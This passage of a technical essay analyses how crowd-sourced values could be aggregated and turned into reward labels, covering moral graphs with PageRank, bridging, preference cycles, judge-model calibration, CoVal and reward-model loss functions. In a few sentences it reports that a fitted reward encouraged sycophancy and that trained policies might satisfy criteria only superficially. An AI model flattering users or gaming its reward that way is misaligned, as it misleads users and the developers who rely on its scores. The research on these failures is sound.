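The 0.05 is each consideration's one-third share of the random jumps. Solving the equations gives about 0.18 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.47 for C, so PageRank selects C even though it has the fewest votes.

The vote counts of 45, 35 and 20 don't appear in these equations, so C would still win if 90 people had named A, as long as the links stayed the same. A developer could include the votes by making the random jumps land on each consideration in proportion to its votes, but C would still lead with a score of about 0.46. This form of PageRank also treats a link that 55% of people support the same as one that 95% support, unless the developer gives the links different weights.

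The scores depend on which values the graph contains. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem, in which adding near-copies of one candidate response can change the scores of the others. In a moral graph, two nearly identical cards that both link to B would raise B's score more than one card would. Merging similar cards, as the 2024 study did, therefore affects the ranking.

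The 2023 proposal gave $\Gamma$ a setting, $h$, for how far to follow chains of "wiser" judgements, but the post has no formula for it. A simple version would count each person's vote toward the consideration they named and every consideration up to $h$ links above it.

| $h$ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 35 | 20 | A |
| 1 | 45 | 80 | 55 | B |
| 2 | 45 | 80 | 100 | C |

Edelman and Klingefjord hoped to find a setting that would make the model wiser than most users would expect, while its behaviour still seemed grounded in their contributions. In this example, whoever sets $h$ determines which value wins, so a developer should set it before seeing which values rank highest.

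Another approach, called bridging, favours values with support across opposed groups. Collective Constitutional AI used it to choose principles, and Twitter's Community Notes uses it to choose which notes to show. Suppose the 100 participants are 50 strict parents and 50 lenient ones. The strict parents split 40 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C, and the lenient parents split 5 for A, 27 for B and 18 for C. A simple bridging rule ranks each consideration by its support in the group that supports it less. That support is 10% for A, 16% for B and 4% for C, so B ranks first.

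Klingefjord and colleagues reject bridging. They argue that people's values improve over time, and that a rule based on common ground would select values from the middle of the range rather than the most advanced. The Meaning Alignment Institute had argued that the first moral graph bridged divisions without a special formula, since Republicans and Democrats who named different values often agreed that a third was wiser. But the software kept links according to overall agreement, without checking each group separately. A link could have a clear majority because one group strongly supported it, even if the other was divided. Publishing each link's support by group would show how often this happened.

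When the 2024 paper came out, a commenter on the forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked whether there were data on how changing the process affected the results. Researchers could test this for $\Gamma$ by applying different rules to the same graph, without recruiting anyone.

### Does a vote for B also support C?

The 2023 post defends following the links with an example. Alice thinks Betty's consideration is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so it may be reasonable to count Alice as a supporter of Carla's consideration too. The 2024 paper compares this to filling an unusual job. Asking each person for the best candidate they know and following the referrals would probably work better than asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

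The definition of "wiser" supports this argument. If people who have learned to choose by B no longer need A, and people who have learned to choose by C no longer need B, then C should make A unnecessary too. This assumes the relation is transitive.

A parent who starts with value A could reasonably agree that B is wiser, because rules work better when she knows why her son refuses. She might still reject C because she thinks a 10-year-old is too young to manage his own homework. Accepting B as an improvement on her own value doesn't commit her to trusting B's supporters about anything else. The links also record majority judgements, so the people who named B may not be the ones who judged C wiser.

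Support also weakens along a chain. Suppose that 60% of A's supporters accept B as wiser, and 60% of B's supporters accept C. B then has its own 35 votes and 27 from A's supporters, for a total of 62. C has its own 20 votes and 21 from B's supporters. If 60% of the 27 people who moved from A to B would move on to C, C gains about 16 more, for a total of 57. B wins narrowly, whereas transferring every vote gave C all 100.

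Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume transitivity and say it seems to hold for at least one step. Their evidence is the survey question about whether each person's value had ended up in a fair position. The survey didn't ask about values two or more steps away, the cases in which PageRank can overrule the votes. The researchers could test those cases by showing A's supporters a story about someone moving directly from A to C and asking whether that person had become wiser.

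If the model followed C, 80 of the 100 participants in the example could object that they had named something else. Edelman and Klingefjord didn't know whether the public would accept this, and suggested that a lower $h$ would reduce the concern. They defend the approach by arguing that a simple vote loses what a minority knows. A doctor who is very good with patients might have the best idea of how to give bad news, and other people may recognise this when they read the doctor's card, even if few would have thought of it themselves.

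One result in the 2024 study supports this defence. The researchers tested whether the values of people with relevant experience rose in the ranking as more people took part. They used a prompted language model to find 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. These conversations produced 20 values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations, or about 13. As the researchers added links from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly.

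This shows that PageRank can raise a value that would rank lower by vote count. It is much weaker evidence that PageRank finds expertise. The researchers traced one value on one prompt, and most of the people with relevant experience had expressed a different value. They also used experience as a proxy for expertise, so someone who opposes abortion could accept every number and still deny that the winning value was wiser. GPT-4's stories may also have favoured it. Tracing all 20 values, and repeating the analysis with the participants in different random orders, would show whether "Informed Autonomy" was typical.

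### When the judgements form a circle

Following links upwards doesn't lead to a wisest consideration if the links form a cycle. Suppose the participants form three equal groups. The first ranks the considerations C, B, A from most to least wise, the second ranks them B, A, C, and the third ranks them A, C, B. Two of the three groups think B is wiser than A, two think C is wiser than B, and two think A is wiser than C. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority judgements form a cycle, and PageRank gives each consideration a score of one third. Majority preferences between responses can also form a cycle, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

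Edelman and Klingefjord expected cycles to be rare and to show that participants were fighting over power. Each group would call its own value wiser to protect its interests, so the links would point in conflicting directions. The post recommends removing these links and erasing the related votes, so that the process openly fails to settle the dispute and another procedure can handle it. The 2024 graph had one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its links when ranking the values. For such cases, their paper suggests separate personalised models or another method such as voting.

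A cycle isn't a reliable sign of a power struggle. The three groups above could all be sincere, and a cycle could appear by chance if only a few people judged each link. A power struggle can also happen without a cycle. If one group makes up 60% of the participants and always votes for its own interests, every majority link will match its preferences and the graph will have no cycles. Checking for cycles would therefore miss the simplest form of misuse by "the numerous against minorities", which the institute wanted the process to resist.

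Dropping a cycle also removes the evidence of disagreement. Without their links, A, B and C look like three values that nobody has compared, and PageRank still gives each of them one third. A developer would need to tell missing comparisons from real disputes, because asking more people could supply the comparisons but might not resolve a dispute. The study also left out contested links, and the authors say that such gaps leave room for the model's discretion. The model would probably fall back on habits from its earlier training.

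Erasing votes also creates an opportunity for manipulation. A group that can't get its own value to the top might still win a majority on one link, completing a cycle that removes the support for a rival value. It would be safer to keep the links and vote counts, mark the context as disputed and tell users that the crowd did not settle it.

### Choosing several principles at once

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing principles by multi-winner election, in which voters elect several candidates as a group. The candidates are values, and the winners form the model's constitution. The paper reports no trial of the idea. The proposal is attractive because researchers have studied multi-winner elections for years and know which rules give which guarantees. The paper notes that Collective Constitutional AI gathered principles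 from the public without any such guarantee.

One important guarantee is proportionality. Suppose a consideration set has three places, and 60 participants approve of three considerations about firm rules while the other 40 approve of three about understanding the child. Choosing the three considerations with the most approvals would give every place to the first group, whereas a proportional rule would give it two places and the second group one. Klingefjord and colleagues' sketch of the training step retrieves only the highest-ranked value for each context, so a large minority could have none of its values represented.

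The values in a proportional set may conflict. For example, a reply that sets firm rules may leave the boy little room to take responsibility, and an election result wouldn't show how to balance the two. But the moral graph's links offer guidance on such conflicts. A developer could combine the methods by using the links to remove values that nearly everyone considers less wise than another value, then holding a proportional election among the rest.

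Bachmann and colleagues also describe standards for judging a whole AI system, which would be useful for comparing versions of $\Gamma$. Under the majority criterion, an option that more than half the voters rank first should win. PageRank on the links can break this rule, because C would win even if 60 of the 100 participants had named A. Whether this is a fault depends on whether to count the value people named at first or the one they recognised as wiser after reading about it.

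Another standard is that taking part should never leave a person worse off. Complex systems rarely meet such standards perfectly, so the paper proposes counting how often they fail. A developer could remove participants from the data one at a time, run $\Gamma$ again and check whether the values the removed person supported do better.

Any of these elections would have to take place in advance, because a system can't consult the public while a user waits for an answer. The developer could settle a consideration set for each context, so that during a conversation the system would only have to match the prompt to a context. For the parent's question, it would then retrieve a set that participants had already chosen, provided the language model had described the context correctly.

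## Labelling how well responses carry out the chosen values

Once a developer knows which considerations a response should meet, the reward model needs examples of responses that meet them well and others that meet them badly. The labels could come from either of two untested methods that Klingefjord and colleagues sketched. One rates completions against the top value for the context, and the other orders completions by their values' places in the graph.

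### Rating responses or ordering them by value

With ratings, two completions that aim at the same value can get different scores, because the label depends on what each one does.

With ordering, the label depends only on the value each completion was written for. In the homework example, participants judged C (help the child take responsibility) wiser than B (help the parent understand why the child refuses), and B wiser than A (set firm rules). One completion for each value would give three training pairs, with C's completion preferred to both B's and A's, and B's preferred to A's.

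Ordering completions by the rank of their values takes little work and uses more of the graph than the winning value alone, but it ignores how well each completion carries out its value. Suppose the completion for C, the higher-ranked value, lectures the parent about how children must learn responsibility and suggests nothing to do, while the completion for B offers five good questions to ask the boy. The label still puts the lecture first. This only adds noise if it happens occasionally, but if the language model is generally worse at carrying out C than B, the reward model will learn to prefer bad advice.

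The reward model may also learn to recognize the wording of a values card instead of the value itself. Every completion for C comes from a prompt that contains C's values card, so many may repeat phrases from it, such as "take ownership". The reward model could predict the labels from those phrases alone, and would then give a high score to any reply that used them. The training data can't correct this, because the value and its wording always appear together.

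In a similar test in *VALCON* (2026), a model writes text to express a given value, then judges the text without the original instructions to see whether it still assigns the intended value. A developer could run this check on every completion and discard any that the judge can't match to their card. The check would catch completions that miss their value altogether, but a lecture about responsibility would probably pass.

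Generating one completion per value and then rating them all against the consideration set would be safer. This takes as much work as rating alone, but the reward model's training data would include good attempts at the wrong value as well as poor attempts at the right one.

### Scoring one policy at a time

Klingefjord and colleagues expect the list of attentional policies on each card to make rating much easier. Suppose the card for C has four of them, invented here:

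- decisions the boy could make about when, where or in what order he works
- results of skipping homework that he would face at school, without a penalty from the parent
- chances for him to set a goal and check whether he has met it
- jobs, such as remembering the deadlines, that the parent could hand over to him

One reply proposes a fixed timetable and takes away computer time for every missed evening, but lets the boy choose which subject to start with. It meets only the policy about decisions. Another reply suggests asking him what he dislikes about homework, letting him draw up his own plan, agreeing on a weekly goal that he checks himself, and leaving him to keep track of deadlines. It meets every policy except the one about school. If $z_k$ is 1 when a reply meets policy $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, the adherence score for a card with $m$ policies is

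$$a(p, y, c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

The timetable scores $1/4 = 0.25$ and the other reply scores $3/4 = 0.75$. This formula gives every policy the same weight. The people who endorsed the card may think one policy matters most, and a developer could ask them whether they do.

Deciding when a reply meets a policy is harder, because policies describe what a person pays attention to, which nobody can see in a typed reply. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, separates what an agent attends to, how it interprets the evidence and what it does, then pairs each score with an observable behaviour. For the policy about decisions, the rule could be that the reply must name at least one homework choice the boy makes himself. "Give him more independence" would fail, and "let him choose whether to start before or after dinner" would pass.

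In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria. They wanted the criteria to cover all the behaviour that matters, and each criterion to describe a single behaviour that a grader could judge from the information available. A higher score should always mean more of that behaviour. For example, they score overly harsh and overly soft feedback as separate criteria rather than as opposite ends of one scale.

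C's policy about school fails this test because it describes two behaviours. A reply could mention the teacher's reaction and also recommend a penalty at home, and raters would disagree about whether it passed. Splitting the policy in two would solve this. Other policies may not apply to every conversation. If the parent has already said that the boy keeps track of his own deadlines, a reply shouldn't lose points for not handing that job over, so the developer should leave that policy out of the reply's average.

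Raters may also want to give half marks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared yes-or-no grading with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit, using criteria for research reports. Agreement between judge models and people, measured by macro F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that gives each grade equal weight), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of this drop is expected, since matching someone on three options is harder than on two. But half marks on each policy seem unnecessary anyway, because four yes-or-no questions already give a reply partial credit for the card as a whole.

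Some qualities can't be judged from a single reply. If a model agrees with a user, it may be flattering them, or it might have given the same answer without knowing their opinion. Gaebler and colleagues test for this by changing the prompt, for example by removing the user's opinion, and checking whether the substance of the answer changes. To find out whether advice about homework depends on the child's sex, a developer could replace "son" with "daughter" and compare the replies.

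### People or a judge model

Human ratings are relatively inexpensive. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, paid raters in the United States at least $15.50 an hour. Rating four replies to each of 1,000 prompts on eight policies would take 32,000 judgements. At 20 seconds each, one person would need about 178 hours, which would cost roughly $2,750 at that rate. The cost rises if several people label everything, or if the developer rewrites the criteria and has to start again. Judge models cost money too. Gaebler and colleagues used only 89 of their 329 criteria in their experiments, partly to reduce the cost of grading.

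Judge models agree with people fairly well on narrow written criteria. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, six people labelled whether responses committed a specified violation, with two people covering each of 90 cases. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

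Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's kappa was 0.71, which implies that $p_e$ was about 0.54. The kappa between people was 0.76.

Three other papers report similar checks. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a small open model to judge whether reasoning met each of 664 criteria. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for testing judge models criterion by criterion, compared its automatic labels with human labels on 160 cases. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked experts and judge models which of two outputs was better overall.

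| Source | Judgement | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Does the response commit this violation? | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* | Does the reasoning meet this criterion? | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| *RubricEval* | Does the response follow this instruction? | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Which output is better overall? (best judge) | 75.3% | 0.44 |

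The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the figures fit the idea that specific questions are easier to judge than general ones. They are weaker evidence about values cards, because whether a reply helps a child take responsibility is more open to interpretation than whether it follows an instruction. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) cites earlier research in which the reliability of judge models varied substantially with the model, the dataset and the quality being judged. Human raters also have trouble with interpretive criteria. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators agreed more about whether a response validated the user than about whether it adopted the user's framing of events.

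Judge models can also be too strict. In the study of AI co-scientists, the judges agreed with experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts decided that an output failed a criterion, but less often when they decided that it met one. The paper suggests that judges and experts treated partly met criteria differently. Replies may keep roughly the same order if a judge is equally strict about every policy, but if it is stricter about one, the reward model will undervalue replies that meet that policy.

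Model judges can agree with one another and still disagree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarified criteria without using human labels. Afterwards, the judges agreed more with one another, but no more with people. Clearer wording can lead several models to the same reading, which may still differ from what people meant. A single judge's scores can also be consistent but differ from people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them could hardly explain any large difference between their ratings and a judge's.

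Changing the judge's instructions can still help. *Agreement Without Alignment* reviews research showing that judges tend to agree more with people when each criterion has typical examples and context and is judged in a separate request. More complicated criteria tend to reduce agreement. For C, this means asking four short questions separately, each with an example of a pass and a fail, instead of asking the judge to score the whole card in one request.

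### Calibrating a judge on a human-labelled sample

A developer who uses a judge model therefore needs some human labels. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* describes three useful checks. In the first, three people scored the same 30 responses. In the second, the researchers compared the judge with an outside dataset of about 2,000 human-labelled comments for each quality. In the third, they had the judge score 600 responses five times to see whether its scores changed. No such outside dataset exists for values cards, so the developer would have to make one.

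The sample should be random and exclude any reply the developer looked at while writing the judge's instructions. At least two people should label each case separately. If they often disagree, the policy probably needs rewriting, and the problem may not be with the judge. The developer should then measure the judge's accuracy separately on replies that people say meet a policy and on replies that people say don't, because a single agreement rate would hide a judge that is too strict.

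Suppose people decide that replies meet a policy in 100 of 200 cases. The judge agrees on 70 of these and on 95 of the other 100. In a larger batch without human labels, let $q$ be the share of cases that the judge marks as met and $\pi$ the share that people would mark as met. Then

$$q = 0.70\,\pi + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)$$

If the judge marks 40% of replies as meeting the policy, people would probably mark about $0.35/0.65 \approx 54\%$. People would agree with about 94% of the judge's passes ($0.70 \times 0.54 / 0.40$), but they would also pass about 27% of the replies it fails ($0.30 \times 0.54 / 0.60$).

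The developer can replace the judge's ones and zeros with these probabilities. If the judge gave the two homework replies the marks described earlier, and its error rates were the same for all four policies, the replies' scores would change from 0.75 and 0.25 to about 0.77 and 0.44. Their order would stay the same, but the gap would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.33. With separate error rates for each policy, the order could change.

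Estimating a separate error rate for each policy takes more labels. With 50 labelled cases for a policy and 85% agreement, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The 2024 moral graph had 85 cards, so with four policies per card and 50 cases per policy, there would be 17,000 judgements. At 20 seconds per judgement, that is about 94 hours per person. This is affordable, though a developer could begin with the cards that win in some context.

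The correction also assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the style or source of a reply. A judge may be more lenient with long replies, or with those from certain models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) tested for bias towards certain models and found that its judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did on a five-point scale, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference between the two was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$), but the human-rated sample had only 54 submissions per task, too few to rule out a small bias. People can be biased too, as the effect of length on PRISM participants' ratings showed.

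### Labels from publicly chosen principles

Huang and colleagues used principles chosen by members of the public to guide a judge model's labels, then trained a language model on the results. They recruited 1,002 American adults who knew something about generative AI. The participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and to cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

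To choose among these, they multiplied the estimated share of people who agreed with a statement in one opinion group by the share who agreed in the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. They chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They then reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

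In Constitutional AI, the judge model receives a prompt, two responses and one principle drawn at random, and chooses the response that fits the principle better. These choices become training data for a reward model. Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The two models were equally good at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues found less social bias in the public model on all nine dimensions they tested. The difference was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution mentions and Anthropic's does not. The public model's answers to survey questions were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans' opinions across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often. Raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They slightly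 favoured the Anthropic model for harmlessness, according to the paper's text, though its table labels the same scores "harmfulness".

None of these tests measures whether the public model followed the public's principles, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure it. *C3AI* (2025) still described how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle as an open question. The lower bias is encouraging, but a model could become less biased and still ignore most of the 95 ideas.

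Klingefjord and colleagues' objection to vague statements also applies to the finished principles. One principle, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", leaves the judge to decide what is good. Klingefjord and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 to choose the most relevant principle for each turn of the Ritalin conversation. When the parent felt overwhelmed, Claude chose one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security", and it is hard to see which reply that favours. The judge also has no guidance for when principles conflict, a weakness that Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

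The objection is strongest for prompts like the one about homework, where most of the disagreement is about what good advice looks like. It is weaker for principles such as the one against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, which a judge can apply without much interpretation. *C3AI* describes earlier research in which a few general principles produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific ones gave finer control.

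Worked examples could make vague principles easier to apply. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares the problem to law, where judges clarify a rule by applying it to many different cases. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest asking participants to judge particular responses, which would show whether people who agree on a principle also agree on how to apply it.

### CoVal and the exercise behind it

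OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) collected both principles and judgements of responses in one exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 synthetic prompts on subjects where people could reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and explained their choices. They also rated criteria for a good response and could write their own.

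OpenAI also had a judge model rank the same responses by its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the judge's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the judge's earlier training on human preference data may explain some of the agreement. It adopted some of the changes proposed in response to the disagreements, but didn't check the final proposals with participants.

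*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the criteria from this exercise into a dataset for scoring responses. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and the size of the rating showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has a rating only from the person who wrote it.

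The researchers used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. CoVal-full keeps all of these, including those that conflict. CoVal-core usually has four criteria per prompt. The researchers made it by having language models rewrite negative criteria as positive ones, merge those that overlapped and select the most highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other, with some human review.

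In CoVal-full, a response earns points for each criterion it satisfies, or loses them if the criterion has a negative average rating. With $\bar r_i$ for the average rating of criterion $i$, $n_i$ for the number of people who rated it, and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not, the score is

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\, \bar r_i\, n_i^{1/4}}{S_{\max}}$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives only a little extra weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it is worth $6 \times 2 = 12$ points. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it is worth 10 points. One enthusiastic participant can therefore count for almost as much as sixteen moderate ones. CoVal-core is simpler, because the score is just the share of criteria that the response satisfies.

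Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. For each prompt, they took the response that the original crowd had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it in two ways. One rewrite incorporated up to three of the crowd's criteria, and the other aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Then 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new, ranked the three versions.

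When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both versions of CoVal and for new and returning participants. A larger gap between the scores made people more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response. The researchers also averaged the participants' rankings for each prompt, and the scores ordered pairs of responses the same way as this average 75% of the time for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. Agreement with the average is higher partly because averaging removes some of the differences between individuals.

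On the original four responses, agreement with the average ranking was only 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. The people who wrote the criteria had already seen those responses, so one would expect higher agreement on them than on the later ones. Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets because the original responses covered a wider range of scores, but wider gaps should have made people's preferences easier to predict. More likely, agreement was lower because the original responses represented different points of view, while the later ones were three versions of the same response. If so, CoVal's scores work better when responses differ mainly in quality than when they reflect different values.

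The content of CoVal-core also depends heavily on the step that makes the criteria compatible. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants favoured a criterion limiting the reply to those advantages and another one calling for an assessment of gender equality. Of the two, CoVal-core keeps only the second. For a parent who wants to talk to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay", the core criteria include two that are difficult to satisfy together: using a neutral tone without personal opinions, and affirming that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones.

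The same example shows how a label can go wrong. In the published scores, GPT-5's chat version gets a point for affirming that the relationships are equally legitimate. Its reply encourages kindness and respect, but leaves a blank for the family's belief and never says that the relationships are equal. A stricter reader would have given it no point, which, with four criteria, would have lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.25.

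CoVal comes closer than Collective Constitutional AI to scoring responses against considerations for a particular prompt, and people tested its scores on new responses. But participants rated the criteria one at a time and never judged which was wiser, so CoVal-core isn't fully a consideration set. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare finished models, not to train a reward model. They warn that a policy trained on the scores might learn to satisfy the criteria superficially.

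### A reward made of written criteria

Gaebler and colleagues trained models with a reward based on 89 written criteria, which came from Anthropic's constitution rather than from a crowd. A judge model scored each response on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of these scores. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model rank responses according to the constitution and found the weights that best predicted its rankings. They then picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned models on those responses.

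Changing a weight changed the trained model in the expected direction. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less made the responses more conservative, even on political topics that the researchers had left out of training. Increasing the reward for fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful. A developer with a moral graph could use the same design and ask participants to set the weights.

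The model the researchers were training also scored the criteria and ranked the responses, so a misunderstanding could affect both the scores and the weights. Separate criteria at least make some of these errors visible. The researchers found that their fitted reward encouraged sycophancy, and penalising sycophancy made the trained models much less sensitive to users' opinions. In another experiment, which used preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while those limited to the written criteria reproduced much less of it.

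## Training the reward model on the labels

After labelling, the developer has a table in which each row holds a prompt, a response, a consideration and a judgement of how well the response carries out that consideration. The developer usually starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, so the model doesn't have to learn what "let him choose when to start" means from a few thousand rows.

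### Prompt and response alone, or with the consideration

The simplest reward model takes only the prompt and the response and outputs a score $r(x, y)$. The considerations affect the score only through the labels used in training. In the homework example, raters would judge replies against B (understand why the child refuses) and C (help him take responsibility), and the model would learn which replies tend to do well on prompts like this one. Scoring takes little compute because it doesn't require searching the moral graph. But the model gives no reasons for its scores, and if new participants rank A (set firm rules) highest, the developer has to relabel the replies and train the model again.

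A model can instead take the text of the consideration as a third input, giving $r(x, y, c)$. The developer can then score the timetable separately against A, B and C and see which ones it does not satisfy well. If A replaces B, the developer can change the input without changing the weights. However, the system has to select considerations before it can score anything. A developer who trains a policy on a fixed list of prompts can make the selection once for each prompt, but a live conversation needs a new selection at every turn.

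Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built a reward model with this kind of input in *RLBFF*. They used 40,821 samples in which people had written a paragraph or so about each response. A language model extracted short principles from these comments, such as "clarity", and noted whether the response satisfied them. The researchers dropped principles that a response only partly satisfied. They also dropped any principle unless every other annotator of that response had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. Requiring this agreement makes sense for clarity, but with contested values it would delete whatever only a minority had noticed.

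The model learned to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. Its score is

$$r(x, y, c) = \ln P(\text{Yes}) - \ln P(\text{No})$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2, the score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The model produces only one token, so scoring takes less than a tenth of a second.

One of their experiments suggests that the model uses the principle it is given. The researchers normally gave it a principle suited to each category of test question. When they instead gave it "accuracy of information" for every question, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench and from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench. Both are public tests of whether reward models prefer the better response.

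A values card is harder to apply than a principle like "clarity". More than half of the distinct principles in the NVIDIA data are single words, and the researchers tested principle-following on ones such as clarity, accuracy and relevance, which were also the most common in training. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a model trained to follow principles it has not seen before, which a developer needs in order to update values without retraining. Whether this works for something like "jobs that the parent could hand over to him" is unknown, so the developer would have to test it on cards left out of training.

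Putting the consideration in the input doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. If every homework reply in the training data comes with card C, the model can predict the labels from the replies alone. The developer can prevent this by labelling the same reply against several considerations. For example, the timetable would get a "yes" for A and a "no" for B, so the model would have to use the consideration to predict both labels correctly.

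The choice of considerations also affects accuracy. In a small experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), language models judged responses barely any better when they used principles they had written themselves. Filtered principles raised their scores by a further 1.5 to 4 points. But the researchers filtered by keeping the principles that led to scores matching the known right answers, which a developer scoring new replies doesn't have. In a system based on a moral graph, the developer would have to use participants' judgements to filter the principles.

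### Choosing what to minimise

The loss depends on the kind of label. In the formulas below, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score into a probability, $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response, and $r_l$ is the score of the other response.

| Label | Loss for one example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, $z$ | $-z \ln \sigma(r) - (1-z)\ln(1-\sigma(r))$ | Raters checked one attentional policy at a time |
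| A rating, $s$ | $(r - s)^2$ | Raters use the scale in the same way |
| The preferred response | $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | Raters compared two replies |
| The preferred response and how much better it is, $m$ | $-m \ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ | Raters also gave the strength of their preference |
| The share of raters who chose response 1, $z$ | $-z \ln \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-z) \ln \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$ | Several raters compared the same pair |
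| One rating per consideration, $s_k$ | $\sum_k (r_k - s_k)^2$ | Every reply has ratings on the same fixed list |

Yes-or-no classification suits values cards best, because raters can check each attentional policy separately. It also gives the score a natural zero, which comparisons lack, because a positive score means the reply probably meets the policy. The labels can be probabilities as well as 0 or 1, so if the developer has corrected a judge model's marks to probabilities such as 0.94 and 0.27, those numbers can go straight into the formula.

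Regression suits labels that are already numbers. A reply that meets three of four policies has a target of 0.75, and if the model predicts 0.6, the squared-error loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Regression works less well with raw ratings from many people, since one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80.

The Bradley-Terry loss, in the third row of the table, avoids this problem but makes assumptions about the raters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists them: every response has one true value, each rater sees that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a rater's biases towards two responses follows the same bell-shaped distribution for every prompt. The judgment of a parent who believes in firm rules is therefore treated as an inaccurate measurement of the same quantity everyone else is measuring. This is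 a strange way to describe a disagreement about values, and it can leave minorities with a score that reflects other people's views.

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the Bradley-Terry model. To pick the best of several responses, a developer only needs scores that put them in the right order, and an ordinary yes-or-no classifier can provide those. Raters who have checked responses against a card have already produced the labels needed to train that classifier.

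### One pair, with and without a split vote

Suppose the reward model gives two homework replies scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the label marks that reply as preferred, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$.

Now suppose that ten raters compared the replies and only seven chose the higher-scoring one. Recording the majority's choice would hide the other three votes. A soft label keeps them by setting $z$ to 0.7:

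$$L = -0.7 \ln 0.69 - 0.3 \ln 0.31 \approx 0.61$$

The loss is higher with the soft label, even though the model's prediction almost matches it. Training changes the gap between the scores more strongly when the predicted probability is further from the label. With the majority label, the difference is $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$, so training pushes the scores further apart. With the soft label, it is only about 0.01. The loss for the soft label is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, where the model predicts exactly 70%. The loss for the majority label has no minimum because it keeps falling as the scores move apart.

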